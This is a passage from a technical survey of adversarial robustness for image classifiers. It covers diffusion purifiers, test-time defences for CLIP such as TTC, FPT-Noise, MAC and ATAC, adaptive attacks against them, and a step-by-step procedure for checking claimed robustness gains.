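The "any error" figures are harsher than ten draws on the final perturbation would be, because the attack runs for up to 100 steps and can check up to 1,000 draws, stopping at the first error. A perturbation that caused one error by chance might not cause another in ten new draws. The majority vote is less affected by isolated errors and is the fairer measure of what a careful developer could achieve. DiffPure's 39.45% is still far below the 66.10% that Lee and Kim list under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network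 of the same architecture.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's selection of draws is unnecessary once the gradients are correct. The majority-vote results support this, since the difference for DiffPure is only three images and DiffHammer does worse on GDMP. But DiffHammer found an error on 18 more DiffPure images than the standard attack did, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Selecting draws may help an attacker who needs only one success, even if it doesn't help against a majority vote.

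Results on ImageNet were similar at a perturbation size of 4/255. Across two classifiers and both purifiers, the standard attack reduced accuracy to 12% to 21% when any wrong prediction for an image counted as a failure, and to 30% to 33% under majority voting.

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers reported robust accuracy above 92% on CIFAR-10. Attacks that omit the guidance gradient have no useful information about how to change the input. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, majority-vote accuracy fell to between 26% and 28%. Accuracy was below 5% when a single error in 128 draws counted as a failure, but that test is very strict, since even a 1% chance of error per draw produces at least one error in 128 draws about 72% of the time.

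### Purification with adversarial training

The tests of diffusion purifiers so far used ordinary classifiers. Adversarial training and purification might still work well together if each stopped attacks that the other missed. DiffPure's developers reported such a benefit using adjoint gradients, but Lee and Kim found the opposite with better gradients. They placed a diffusion purifier in front of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and attacked the combination at 8/255:

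| Underlying model | No purification (%) | 100 noise steps (%) | 200 noise steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32 | 54.02 | 51.52 |
| Gowal and colleagues' 2021 network | 69.03 | 58.24 | 52.97 |

The TRADES network's loss at 100 noise steps is small enough to be random variation, but the stronger network, which had also trained on generated images, lost 10.8 points, so the diffusion purifier removed much of the robustness it had gained in training. The attack used the same five denoising steps as the defence, so it could compute gradients through the actual purifier, and it averaged each gradient over 20 draws. The experiment didn't count repeated submissions, and counting them could only have lowered the purified accuracies. Wang, Fu and colleagues also warn that the main diffusion purifiers may weaken robust models.

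One possible reason is that purifiers change images more than attackers do. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) compares clean ImageNet images with DiffPure's versions of them. The similarity score it reports corresponds to a typical change of about 14/255 per pixel value, while the usual ImageNet attack budget is 4/255. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for changes within the budget, but an attacker who can influence how the purifier redraws an image may be able to cause much larger ones.

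Kassis and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier behind it, using exact gradients, 128 draws and a majority vote. Accuracy fell to 0.78%. The attack made smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and was limited by perceived difference instead of an ℓ∞ budget. The classifier had not been trained against such changes, so the result can't be compared with the 58.24% in Lee and Kim's experiment.

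Another way to combine the two methods is to train the purifier on attacked images. DISCO, for example, learns to turn an attacked image back into the original. But the attacks it trains on target only the classifier, so it never learns to resist perturbations designed for the purifier. This probably explains why its accuracy fell to zero when Lee and Kim attacked the complete defence.

Applying the min-max objective to a diffusion purifier would require attacking the complete defence throughout training. With ten attack steps, 20 draws and 100 denoising steps, each weight update would need 20,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion network per image. Using fewer draws or steps would reduce the computation but weaken the inner attack. A weak inner attack is probably what went wrong when Sitawarin and colleagues trained their random transformations adversarially.

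Chen and Lu trained a purifier with a loss similar to DISCO's, using a network that also learns to fill in hidden parts of images. The purifier altered clean ImageNet pictures much less than DiffPure did, by roughly 5/255 per pixel value. They report that, when trained only on CIFAR-10, it outperformed ImageNet-trained diffusion purifiers on ImageNet. Their tests used non-adaptive attacks, so the results support using the purifier only against attackers who don't know it is there.

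## Test-time defences for CLIP, with and without adversarial fine-tuning

Many developers use CLIP's published weights unchanged because adversarial fine-tuning lowers its accuracy across the wide range of images it can classify. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several test-time defences that leave the weights alone, and some report gains of 40 to 80 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from transfer attacks, which are computed on CLIP without the defence. When attackers account for the defence, most of the gain disappears. On adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the gains are usually small even under transfer attacks.

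### How CLIP classifies and how fine-tuning changes it

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding f(x), the list of numbers that the image encoder produces, with the embedding t_k of a short text for each class. It converts the cosine similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x), t_k)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(f(x), t_j)/T\big)}$$

The constant T is usually 0.01, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. With two classes and similarities of 0.28 for cat and 0.24 for dog, the probabilities are about 98% and 2%. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that CLIP's clean accuracy averaged 61.51% over 16 datasets. A ten-step PGD attack reduced that to 2.70% at a budget of 1/255 and 0.09% at 4/255.

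TeCoA, the simplest form of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP, keeps the text embeddings fixed and trains the image encoder to match perturbed images to the correct class text. If L is the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

FARE needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original encoder and trains the new encoder to give a perturbed image the embedding that f₀ gives the unaltered one:

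$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x) \big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

TeCoA's loss depends on the classes in the fine-tuning dataset, while FARE's keeps the encoder's features close to the original CLIP's. This probably explains why FARE preserves more clean accuracy. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with each method on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using a two-step attack at 1/255. Average clean accuracy on the 16 datasets fell to 51.02% with FARE and 40.25% with TeCoA. Robust accuracy at 1/255 was 20.00% with FARE and 26.54% with TeCoA. They also tested PMG-AFT, which adds two terms to TeCoA's loss to keep the model close to the original CLIP. It reached 42.30% clean and 28.76% robust accuracy.

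### Test-time counterattack

Test-time counterattack (TTC), the defence that Xing and colleagues propose, changes the image instead of the encoder. They noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of an unaltered one, and called this "false stability". In their interpretation, the attack has trapped the image in a small region where its embedding hardly changes. TTC uses the unusual stability to detect attacked images and then pushes them out of that region:

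1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 per pixel value and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length:

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|_2}{\|f(x)\|_2}$$

2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as unattacked and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and take two PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from f(x), keeping the total change within 4/255.
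4. Average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, giving later ones more weight. Add the result to the image and classify it.

If an embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, τ is 0.15 and TTC counterattacks. With the default settings, the perturbation after the second step gets about 87% of the weight in the average.

The counterattack has no target class. It moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it, but *ATAC* points out that nothing in the counterattack's objective steers the embedding towards the correct class.

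Raising the threshold trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. At 0.1, TTC rarely counterattacks, and CLIP has 61.46% clean accuracy and 18.14% robust accuracy at 1/255. At 0.4, TTC counterattacks far more often, and clean accuracy falls to 47.75% while robust accuracy rises to 44.52%.

### Results on the original CLIP

The table shows Xing and colleagues' results, averaged over 16 datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, in percent. They used two counterattack steps at the smaller attack budget and five at the larger one, and fine-tuned TeCoA and FARE at the budget tested.

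| Model or defence | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.51 / 2.70 | 61.51 / 0.09 |
| With random noise | 61.61 / 3.86 | 61.61 / 0.06 |
| With anti-adversaries | 57.35 / 12.01 | 57.32 / 0.53 |
| With hedge defense | 56.62 / 13.81 | 56.62 / 1.19 |
| With TTE (flips and crops) | 61.79 / 33.28 | 61.79 / 7.79 |
| With TTC | 59.75 / 39.17 | 55.99 / 20.63 |
| TeCoA, no test-time defence | 40.25 / 26.54 | 35.57 / 10.03 |
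| FARE, no test-time defence | 51.02 / 20.00 | 46.17 / 3.67 |

TTC seems to beat adversarial fine-tuning on both measures, but the attacks weren't equivalent. The attacker had full access to the TeCoA and FARE classifiers, but for the test-time defences had access only to CLIP and computed the perturbations as if there were no defence. TTE shows how much this matters, since it gained about 30 points here at 1/255 but only about two on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models when Pérez and colleagues attacked the whole ensemble.

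TTC also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.69% to 49.39% with two counterattack steps, and to 34.00% with five. This large loss is not visible in the averages.

Xing and colleagues justify the weaker threat model by separating the deployed model, whose weights and gradients the attacker knows, from the counterattack, which the user applies later without the attacker's knowledge. This is realistic when someone computes perturbations on the public CLIP weights and posts the images online to mislead whatever systems process them. It is less realistic for an attack on a particular service, because the attacker could guess that the service uses a published defence, or send it many images and adjust them according to the responses. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might break TTC, and they write out the objective for one but give no results.

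### Better ways to detect attacked images

TTC fails even against some attacks that aren't designed to counter it. In *FPT-Noise*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) computed AutoAttack perturbations on CLIP at 1/255, and TTC's average accuracy on the 16 datasets fell to 6.89%. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) used 100-step PGD on CLIP at 4/255 and measured 6.8% for TTC on ten datasets. They used TTC's default settings, which may mean two counterattack steps instead of the five that Xing and colleagues chose for this budget.

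The detection step seems to be the main weakness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured how far noise moves CLIP's embeddings as the noise gets stronger. Weak noise moved attacked images slightly less than unaltered ones, as Xing and colleagues had found. Stronger noise moved attacked images more, and by a much larger margin. Blur, colour changes and geometric changes produced the same reversal once they were strong enough. A plausible explanation is that the attack puts an image in a small region, and only strong noise moves it out.

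Malik and colleagues use this in a method called drift gating. It adds strong noise to the image, measures how far the embedding moves, and applies an existing defence only if the movement is large. Otherwise, CLIP classifies the original image. They tested it with 100-step PGD at 4/255 and reported the average of clean and robust accuracy. Drift gating raised TTC's average from 65.7% to 71.4% on eight datasets, and from 56.1% to 66.2% on ImageNet and four of its variants.

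These numbers are hard to reconcile with Kim and Um's. An average of 65.7% requires at least 31.4% robust accuracy, even with perfect clean accuracy, but Kim and Um measured 6.8% for TTC at the same budget and number of attack steps. The datasets differ, and the two teams probably also used different settings for TTC. Malik and colleagues computed their attacks on undefended CLIP, so their results support drift gating as a way to spare unaltered images but don't show what happens when an attacker also tries to keep the embedding's movement small.

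FPT-Noise makes a similar change to detection. It adds noise at 4/255 and at 32/255, measures how far each moves the image's embedding, and subtracts the weaker noise's effect from the stronger's. If the difference exceeds 0.32 of the embedding's length, FPT-Noise treats the image as attacked and applies a full two-step counterattack. Below that threshold it usually weakens the counterattack; at a difference of 0.22, for example, it keeps about 37% of the perturbation. It also adjusts the strength of the starting noise for each image, and finishes by averaging predictions over flips and crops, as TTE does.

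Deng and colleagues measured 55.11% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 and 56.86% under AutoAttack, both against an attacker unaware of the defence. Clean accuracy was about 60% in both tests. When they replaced their detection rule with TTC's, robust accuracy fell to 46.72% under PGD and 10.38% under AutoAttack. They also removed two other components in turn but kept the flips and crops throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from TTE.

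Kim and Um's method, MAC (multi-view guided adaptive counterattack), works on two versions of the image, the original and a randomly altered copy:

1. Apply a further random alteration to each version and measure how far its embedding moves, relative to its length. A larger movement suggests a stronger attack.
2. Run a four-step counterattack on each version, with a budget of 8/255.
3. Multiply each counterattack by a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the movement measured in the first step.
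4. Average the class similarities of the two versions.

The weight rises from 12% to 88% as the movement goes from 0.68 to 0.72, so it works almost like an on-off switch. Using more than one version raised robust accuracy by nearly five points. Kim and Um report 45.2% robust accuracy on ten datasets under a 100-step PGD attack that targets CLIP alone at 4/255, while clean accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.7%. MAC is also fairly fast, taking 0.14 seconds per image compared with 0.06 for CLIP alone.

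### Counterattacks on adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

Xing et al. and Deng et al. directly tested whether a test-time defence adds anything to adversarial fine-tuning, which the gains on the original CLIP don't show. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent on 16 datasets under ten-step PGD at 1/255, with the attack computed on the encoder alone.

| Encoder | Tested by | No defence | With TTC | With FPT-Noise |
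|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Xing and colleagues | 2.70 | 39.17 | – |
| TeCoA | Xing and colleagues | 26.54 | 29.06 | – |
| PMG-AFT | Xing and colleagues | 28.76 | 30.81 | – |
| FARE | Xing and colleagues | 20.00 | 33.85 | – |
| Original CLIP | Deng and colleagues | 2.70 | 39.17 | 55.11 |
| TeCoA | Deng and colleagues | 26.38 | – | 29.32 |
| PMG-AFT | Deng and colleagues | 28.61 | 30.81 | 31.83 |
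| FARE | Deng and colleagues | 29.07 | 32.85 | 35.41 |

The gains from adversarial fine-tuning and test-time defences are not additive. TTC raised the original CLIP's robust accuracy by 36.47 points but TeCoA's by only 2.52. FPT-Noise added between 2.94 and 6.34 points to the fine-tuned encoders' robust accuracy. Neither defence lowered the fine-tuned encoders' clean accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

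How much TTC helps FARE depends heavily on the version of FARE. TTC added 13.85 points to Xing and colleagues' version but only 3.78 to Deng and colleagues', which was already nine points more robust. With TTC, the two versions were one point apart.

The gains are probably small because counterattacks exploit the same weakness as attacks. TTC moves the embedding a long way with a small change to the pixels, and adversarial fine-tuning trains the encoder to prevent that. Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the encoder's response to random noise by orders of magnitude. FARE's encoder stayed more sensitive than TeCoA's or PMG-AFT's, which is consistent with its larger gain. Fine-tuning also makes attacked images harder to detect. Xing and colleagues had to compute τ with the original CLIP encoder even when they defended a fine-tuned one, and Malik and colleagues found that the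 difference in movement between attacked and unaltered images largely disappears in adversarially trained models.

In this test, both defences did better on the original CLIP than on any fine-tuned encoder. FPT-Noise reached 55.11% on the original and at most 35.41% on a fine-tuned one. Perturbations computed on the original CLIP are easy to disrupt, but an attacker who knows about the defence can use others, so these results don't show that fine-tuning is harmful. The few points that TTC adds to TeCoA and PMG-AFT could also disappear against such an attacker, as the gains from hedge defense and contrastive reversal did on CIFAR-10.

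### Correcting the embedding

ATAC, short for augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction, doesn't run a counterattack. It makes five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and computes how far each copy's embedding lies from the original's:

$$d_i = f(x_i) - f(x), \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i$$

For an attacked image, the differences tend to point the same way, because each alteration partly undoes the attack. For an unaltered image, they scatter. If the average cosine similarity between the dᵢ and their mean exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with

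$$f^* = f(x) + 7\,\bar{d}$$

and otherwise leaves it unchanged. *ATAC* prints the subtraction in dᵢ the other way round, which would move the embedding away from the copies, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

Suppose the similarity to cat minus the similarity to dog is −0.10 for an attacked cat picture and −0.08 on average for its copies. Averaging predictions, as TTE does, would still give dog. ATAC would add seven times the 0.02 improvement to the original −0.10, giving +0.04, and so predict cat.

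*ATAC* reports 80.94% robust accuracy on 13 datasets under a ten-step PGD attack on CLIP alone at 4/255, compared with 0.11% for undefended CLIP. But ATAC's clean accuracy is only 60.20%. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, ATAC classified 16.45% of unaltered images correctly and 65.55% of attacked ones.

Accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy if the attack is effective, because the attacker could leave the image unchanged. Here the attack helps the defence, because PGD uses the correct label to push the embedding away from the correct class. The direction of that push reveals the label, and ATAC reverses the push.

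Further tests on six datasets, using attacks that did not take ATAC into account, support this explanation. ATAC's accuracy was 81.36% under the ordinary attack and rose to 88.74% when the attacker had a much larger budget of 127.5/255, which makes the push even clearer. Accuracy fell to 54.13% when the attack stopped at the first misclassification, 37.51% when it ignored labels and only moved the embedding away from its original position, and 35.44% when it aimed for a chosen wrong class.

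### Attacks on the complete defence

The ATAC team also designed two adaptive attacks. Both replace the on-off detection rule with a smooth version, so the attacker can compute gradients through it. The Lure attack looks for a perturbation that triggers the correction but still causes a misclassification. The Avoid attack looks for one that fools CLIP without triggering the correction. The team built similar attacks for TTC and ran all of them for ten steps at 4/255.

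The table compares these results with the transfer results for the same defences. It also includes Kim and Um's results for MAC, which come from attacking the complete defence with BPDA. For TTC and ATAC, the last column gives the result of the Lure attack, the stronger of the two.

| Defence | Datasets | Attack on CLIP alone (%) | Attack on the complete defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 6 | 16.46 | 1.28 |
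| ATAC | 6 | 76.67 | 7.21 |
| MAC | 10 | 45.2 | 17.5 |

TTC and ATAC each lost more than 90% of their apparent robustness, and MAC lost about 60%. MAC may be the better defence, or it may have faced a weaker attack. MAC alters its inputs at random, so its result also depends on how well the attack averages over those random alterations. The same team designed both MAC and the attack on it, as with ATAC.

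The team attacked a version of TTC with a counterattack budget of 2/255 instead of the usual 4/255, so the standard version might do slightly better. Kim and Um report 2.4% for TTC in their own adaptive test, but they designed that attack for MAC, so the result doesn't support their claim that MAC resists adaptive attacks better than TTC.

The Avoid attack left ATAC with 24.25% accuracy. The attack's two goals conflict, because raising the loss on the correct class tends to make the copies' embeddings shift in the same direction, which triggers the correction. *ATAC* also lists as an advantage that adaptive attacks take longer against ATAC than against TTC, but 0.65 seconds per image is unlikely to deter an attacker.

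ATAC's remaining 7.21% is close to what brief adversarial fine-tuning achieves. On the same six datasets and at the same budget, the paper's figures average 6.83% for TeCoA and 7.59% for PMG-AFT. ATAC has much higher clean accuracy on these datasets, 57.3% compared with 32.5% for TeCoA. This would be a good result if it held up under stronger attacks, but the attack used only ten steps, which is few for a defence of this kind. An attacker could also try both Lure and Avoid on each image and keep whichever worked. The percentages for the adaptive attacks are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the team used only 240 images per dataset.

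The fine-tuned encoders in these comparisons are also a weak baseline, because they were trained only on Tiny ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, Xing and colleagues' TeCoA encoder kept 3.00% accuracy on ImageNet, while the TeCoA model that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, which was trained on ImageNet, kept 42.5%. The two models also differ in size, but the gap is far larger than any gain from adding a test-time defence to a fine-tuned CLIP encoder in these tests.

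## Checking a claimed gain with adaptive attacks

Test-time defences for CIFAR-10 classifiers and for CLIP have often looked strong until someone attacked the complete system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist of common mistakes in robustness tests, and Croce and colleagues added six recommendations for defences that run an optimisation at test time. The procedure below combines this advice with lessons from Tramèr and colleagues, who re-evaluated thirteen published defences. Nearly all of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, but better attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence.

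1. Fix the threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and may change.
2. Measure the underlying model's robust accuracy with strong attacks.
3. Transfer strong perturbations from the underlying model to the complete defence.
4. Attack the complete defence using only its output scores, then only its predicted classes.
5. Attack the complete defence with gradients.
6. Where gradients are missing, approximate them with BPDA. Where the defence is random, average them with EOT.
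7. For each image, keep the worst result from any attack.

Each new attack can lower the defence's measured robust accuracy but cannot raise it. The evaluator can therefore stop once that accuracy falls to the underlying model's level, because the defence no longer shows a gain. If the accuracy stays above that level after every attack, the claimed gain is more credible but still unproven.

### When AutoAttack is enough

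Changing a network's initial weights or training data affects only its final weights. It is still an ordinary fixed network, so running AutoAttack on both versions is usually enough to check a claimed gain. This also holds if the defence applies a fixed set of flips and crops. AutoAttack alone is not usually enough if the defence has zero gradients, makes random choices or runs an optimisation at test time.

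*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests a new training method with AutoAttack alone, at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. It argues that masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated the results because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. This argument is reasonable for a standard network, but Square Attack is usually much weaker than the gradient attacks, so it would catch only fairly severe masking.

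New losses and unusual settings need more careful checking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of β. AutoAttack's developers had also tested it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of these four, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

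### The threat model and the baseline

For most defences in the preceding sections, the attacker tries to cause any misclassification, may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this knowledge by Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A defence may keep its random choices secret if it draws new ones for every prediction, but it can't rely on adding the same secret vector to every output, because an attacker could recover the vector by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

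The evaluator's attacks must also stay within the threat model. If a defence is claimed to be robust at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, a successful perturbation of size 2 doesn't refute the claim.

The evaluator should then measure the underlying model again on the images chosen for the test, because published baselines can be badly wrong. One of the corrections that Croce and colleagues tested was built on a model with 65.4% accuracy under a 100-step attack, but APGD reduced that to 7.7%. If later work has lowered a published figure, the lower one is the correct baseline.

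### Transfer attacks and the SODEF case

Transferring perturbations from the underlying model takes little compute and doesn't rely on the defence's own gradients, which may be useless. But the evaluator has to transfer the right images, as SODEF shows.

SODEF passes the features of an adversarially trained network through a layer that solves a differential equation. Its developers designed the equation so that small changes in the features die away as the solution settles. They reported 57.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a TRADES network, compared with 53.69% for the network alone. They ran AutoAttack on the complete defence and also tested the defence on images that AutoAttack had generated against the TRADES network.

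Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer test on 1,000 images and compared it with a transfer from APGD:

| Budget | TRADES alone, AutoAttack (%) | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack (%) | SODEF, transferred APGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.2 |

With AutoAttack's images, SODEF seems to add 7.0 points in the ℓ∞ norm. With APGD's images, it loses 1.7.

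The difference arises because AutoAttack returns the original image by default when it fails, as it did on 539 of the 1,000 images. If the TRADES network had about 85% clean accuracy, like the published one, roughly 150 more images came back unaltered because the network already misclassified them. That leaves only about 310 perturbed images among those sent to SODEF.

Those 310 perturbations were probably also weak, because AutoAttack stops once the model misclassifies an image, which tends to leave the image just past the decision boundary.

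Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD for 100 steps on every image and kept the perturbation with the highest loss, even if it hadn't fooled the TRADES network. They did this with three losses and counted an image as robust only if SODEF withstood all three perturbations.

A larger version of SODEF had the same problem. Its developers claimed that SODEF raised the underlying model's robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%. Transferred APGD reduced that to 65.02%. Only 64.20% of images survived both this attack and AutoAttack on the complete defence, so the claimed gain of 4.72 points became a loss of 2.36.

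Evaluators can also attack the defended model with perturbations made on other models. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a model as similar as possible to the defended one and trained on the same data, as well as a strong adversarially trained network. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that perturbations from adversarially trained models transfer better than those from standard ones.

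Even good transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they usually can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes in the input then make the network's output jump, which makes the gradient unreliable. Its developers relied on transfer attacks to check for this problem and claimed 50.0% robust accuracy when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

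### Attacks without gradients

The next step is to run Square Attack on the output scores and RayS on the predicted classes. Both should normally succeed less often than gradient attacks. If the complete defence does no better than the underlying model against RayS, its apparent gain probably came from interfering with stronger attacks.

These attacks need many queries, sometimes more than 100,000 per image. A decision-based attack in the anti-adversaries paper left 86.0% accuracy both with and without the defence, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. The attack had barely worked, so the equal scores were little evidence of how much robustness the defence adds. Croce and colleagues ran the RayS attack with 10,000 queries, and it was far more effective.

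Randomised defences can also defeat gradient-free attacks, because the output changes between queries even when the image stays the same. An attack's failure for this reason is poor evidence of robustness.

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) combines these tests well. It applies AutoAttack, RayS and APGD with EOT directly to the complete defence. It then transfers the same three attacks from the underlying model, along with three versions of APGD that always return a perturbed image.

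### Gradient attacks on the complete defence

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary gradient descent through every part of the defence, and adding complications only if that fails. Their attack on mixup inference shows the benefit of this approach. Mixup inference blends the input with other images, giving the input a weight of 0.6, and averages the predictions over 15 blends. The underlying model had 42.5% robust accuracy, and the defence's developers measured about 57% for the complete defence under their own adaptive attack.

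That attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations. If each perturbation fails, their average is unlikely to do much better. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over the blends at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9% and the gain from about 14 points to 1.4.

Randomness also inflated the results for ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its developers used BPDA for the reconstruction but didn't average over the random deletions. Averaging over 40 random deletions per attack step reduced robust accuracy from 35% to 15% for the version with ordinary training and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained one. The same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net reduced robustness, probably because its adversarial training also used the weaker attack.

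A useful check is to fix the random choices. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, possibly a bug. When Croce and colleagues did this with contrastive reversal, accuracy under attack fell only from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness explained little of the defense's remaining robustness.

When a step has no usable gradient, the evaluator should first try to write a differentiable version of it. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can apply BPDA to that step alone and keep exact gradients everywhere else.

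The attack's loss must also match what the attacker needs. Another of the thirteen defences has a detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. The developers' attack raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, even if the classifier predicted a different class. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time, made the classifier predict it, and then raised that class's detector score. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

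Finally, the attack has to run long enough. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack on an ensemble defence one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| That attack repeated several times | 0 |

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps to see whether accuracy falls further, and trying at least ten random starting points. For AID-purifier on SVHN, an attack with 1,000 steps and ten random starting points lowered robust accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%, which reduced the defence's gain but didn't remove it.

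### The worst result for each image

An attacker can try every method on an image and use whichever works. The evaluator should therefore combine results image by image. If A is the set of attacks, including leaving the image unchanged, and F is the complete defence, robust accuracy on n images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{a \in A}\; \mathbf{1}\big[F(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 only if the defence classifies image i correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack fools the defence on images 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and another on images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but together they leave 50%.

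The evaluator should attack the underlying model as thoroughly as the complete defence. Testing the model on the perturbations computed for the complete defence takes almost no extra compute, and some may succeed where earlier attacks failed. If the defence is random, the evaluator should check each final perturbation on new random draws, because a search that stops at the first error also counts errors that happened by chance.

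### Warning signs

Some patterns in the results suggest that an attack isn't working properly:

| Sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer attack is stuck or has a bug |
| Random sampling or gradient-free attacks succeed where gradient attacks fail | The defence masks its gradients |
| Accuracy rises or levels off above chance as the budget grows | The attack is faulty |
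| An adaptive attack does no better than a transfer attack | The adaptive attack doesn't suit the defence |
| Perturbations from another model transfer better than those from the underlying model | The underlying model masks its own gradients |
| Two similar losses give very different results | The attack code may contain an error |

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on those images, so if the budget test shows accuracy above chance at 0.5, the attack has failed.

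In one of Tramèr and colleagues' cases, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with a loss based on score differences. These losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other, so the large gap exposed an error in the developers' code, which left out the step that keeps only the gradient's sign. Without that step, the attack hardly moved some images, because cross-entropy gradients can be 100,000 times smaller on confident predictions than on uncertain ones.

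*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a published defence, Sabre, that failed once one line of its code was fixed. Its developers replied that they had considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the scope of their paper. Access to the code makes such errors much easier to find. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated a set of defences in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

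The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than many researchers assume. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports five checks for its method. Accuracy was 76.31% after one PGD step, 43.65% after 20 steps, and 59.17% under transferred perturbations. It fell to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at larger perturbation budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. Random sampling found no new adversarial examples, but the test used only 100 points per image, whereas Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

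*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) found a defence that passes all five checks but still depends mostly on masked gradients. The defence adds random noise inside the network, and EOT attacks removed most of its apparent benefit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies another problem the checks miss. An attack's loss may combine two goals, such as lowering the correct class's score and raising a wrong one's. If one goal dominates the gradient, the attack can move steadily in a poor direction without getting stuck. Four defences with this problem showed no sign of masked gradients.

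### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Attacks on complicated defences are slow, so evaluators often use only part of the test set. Croce and colleagues mostly used 1,000 images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024. For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

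At 50% accuracy, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is 4.3 points with 512 images, 3.1 with 1,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. Many claimed gains from additions to adversarial training are smaller than three points.

Testing both models on the same images gives a more precise comparison. Most images produce the same result with and without the addition, and only those that change affect the gain. Suppose that, out of n images, b are robust only with the addition and c are robust only without it. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

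$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

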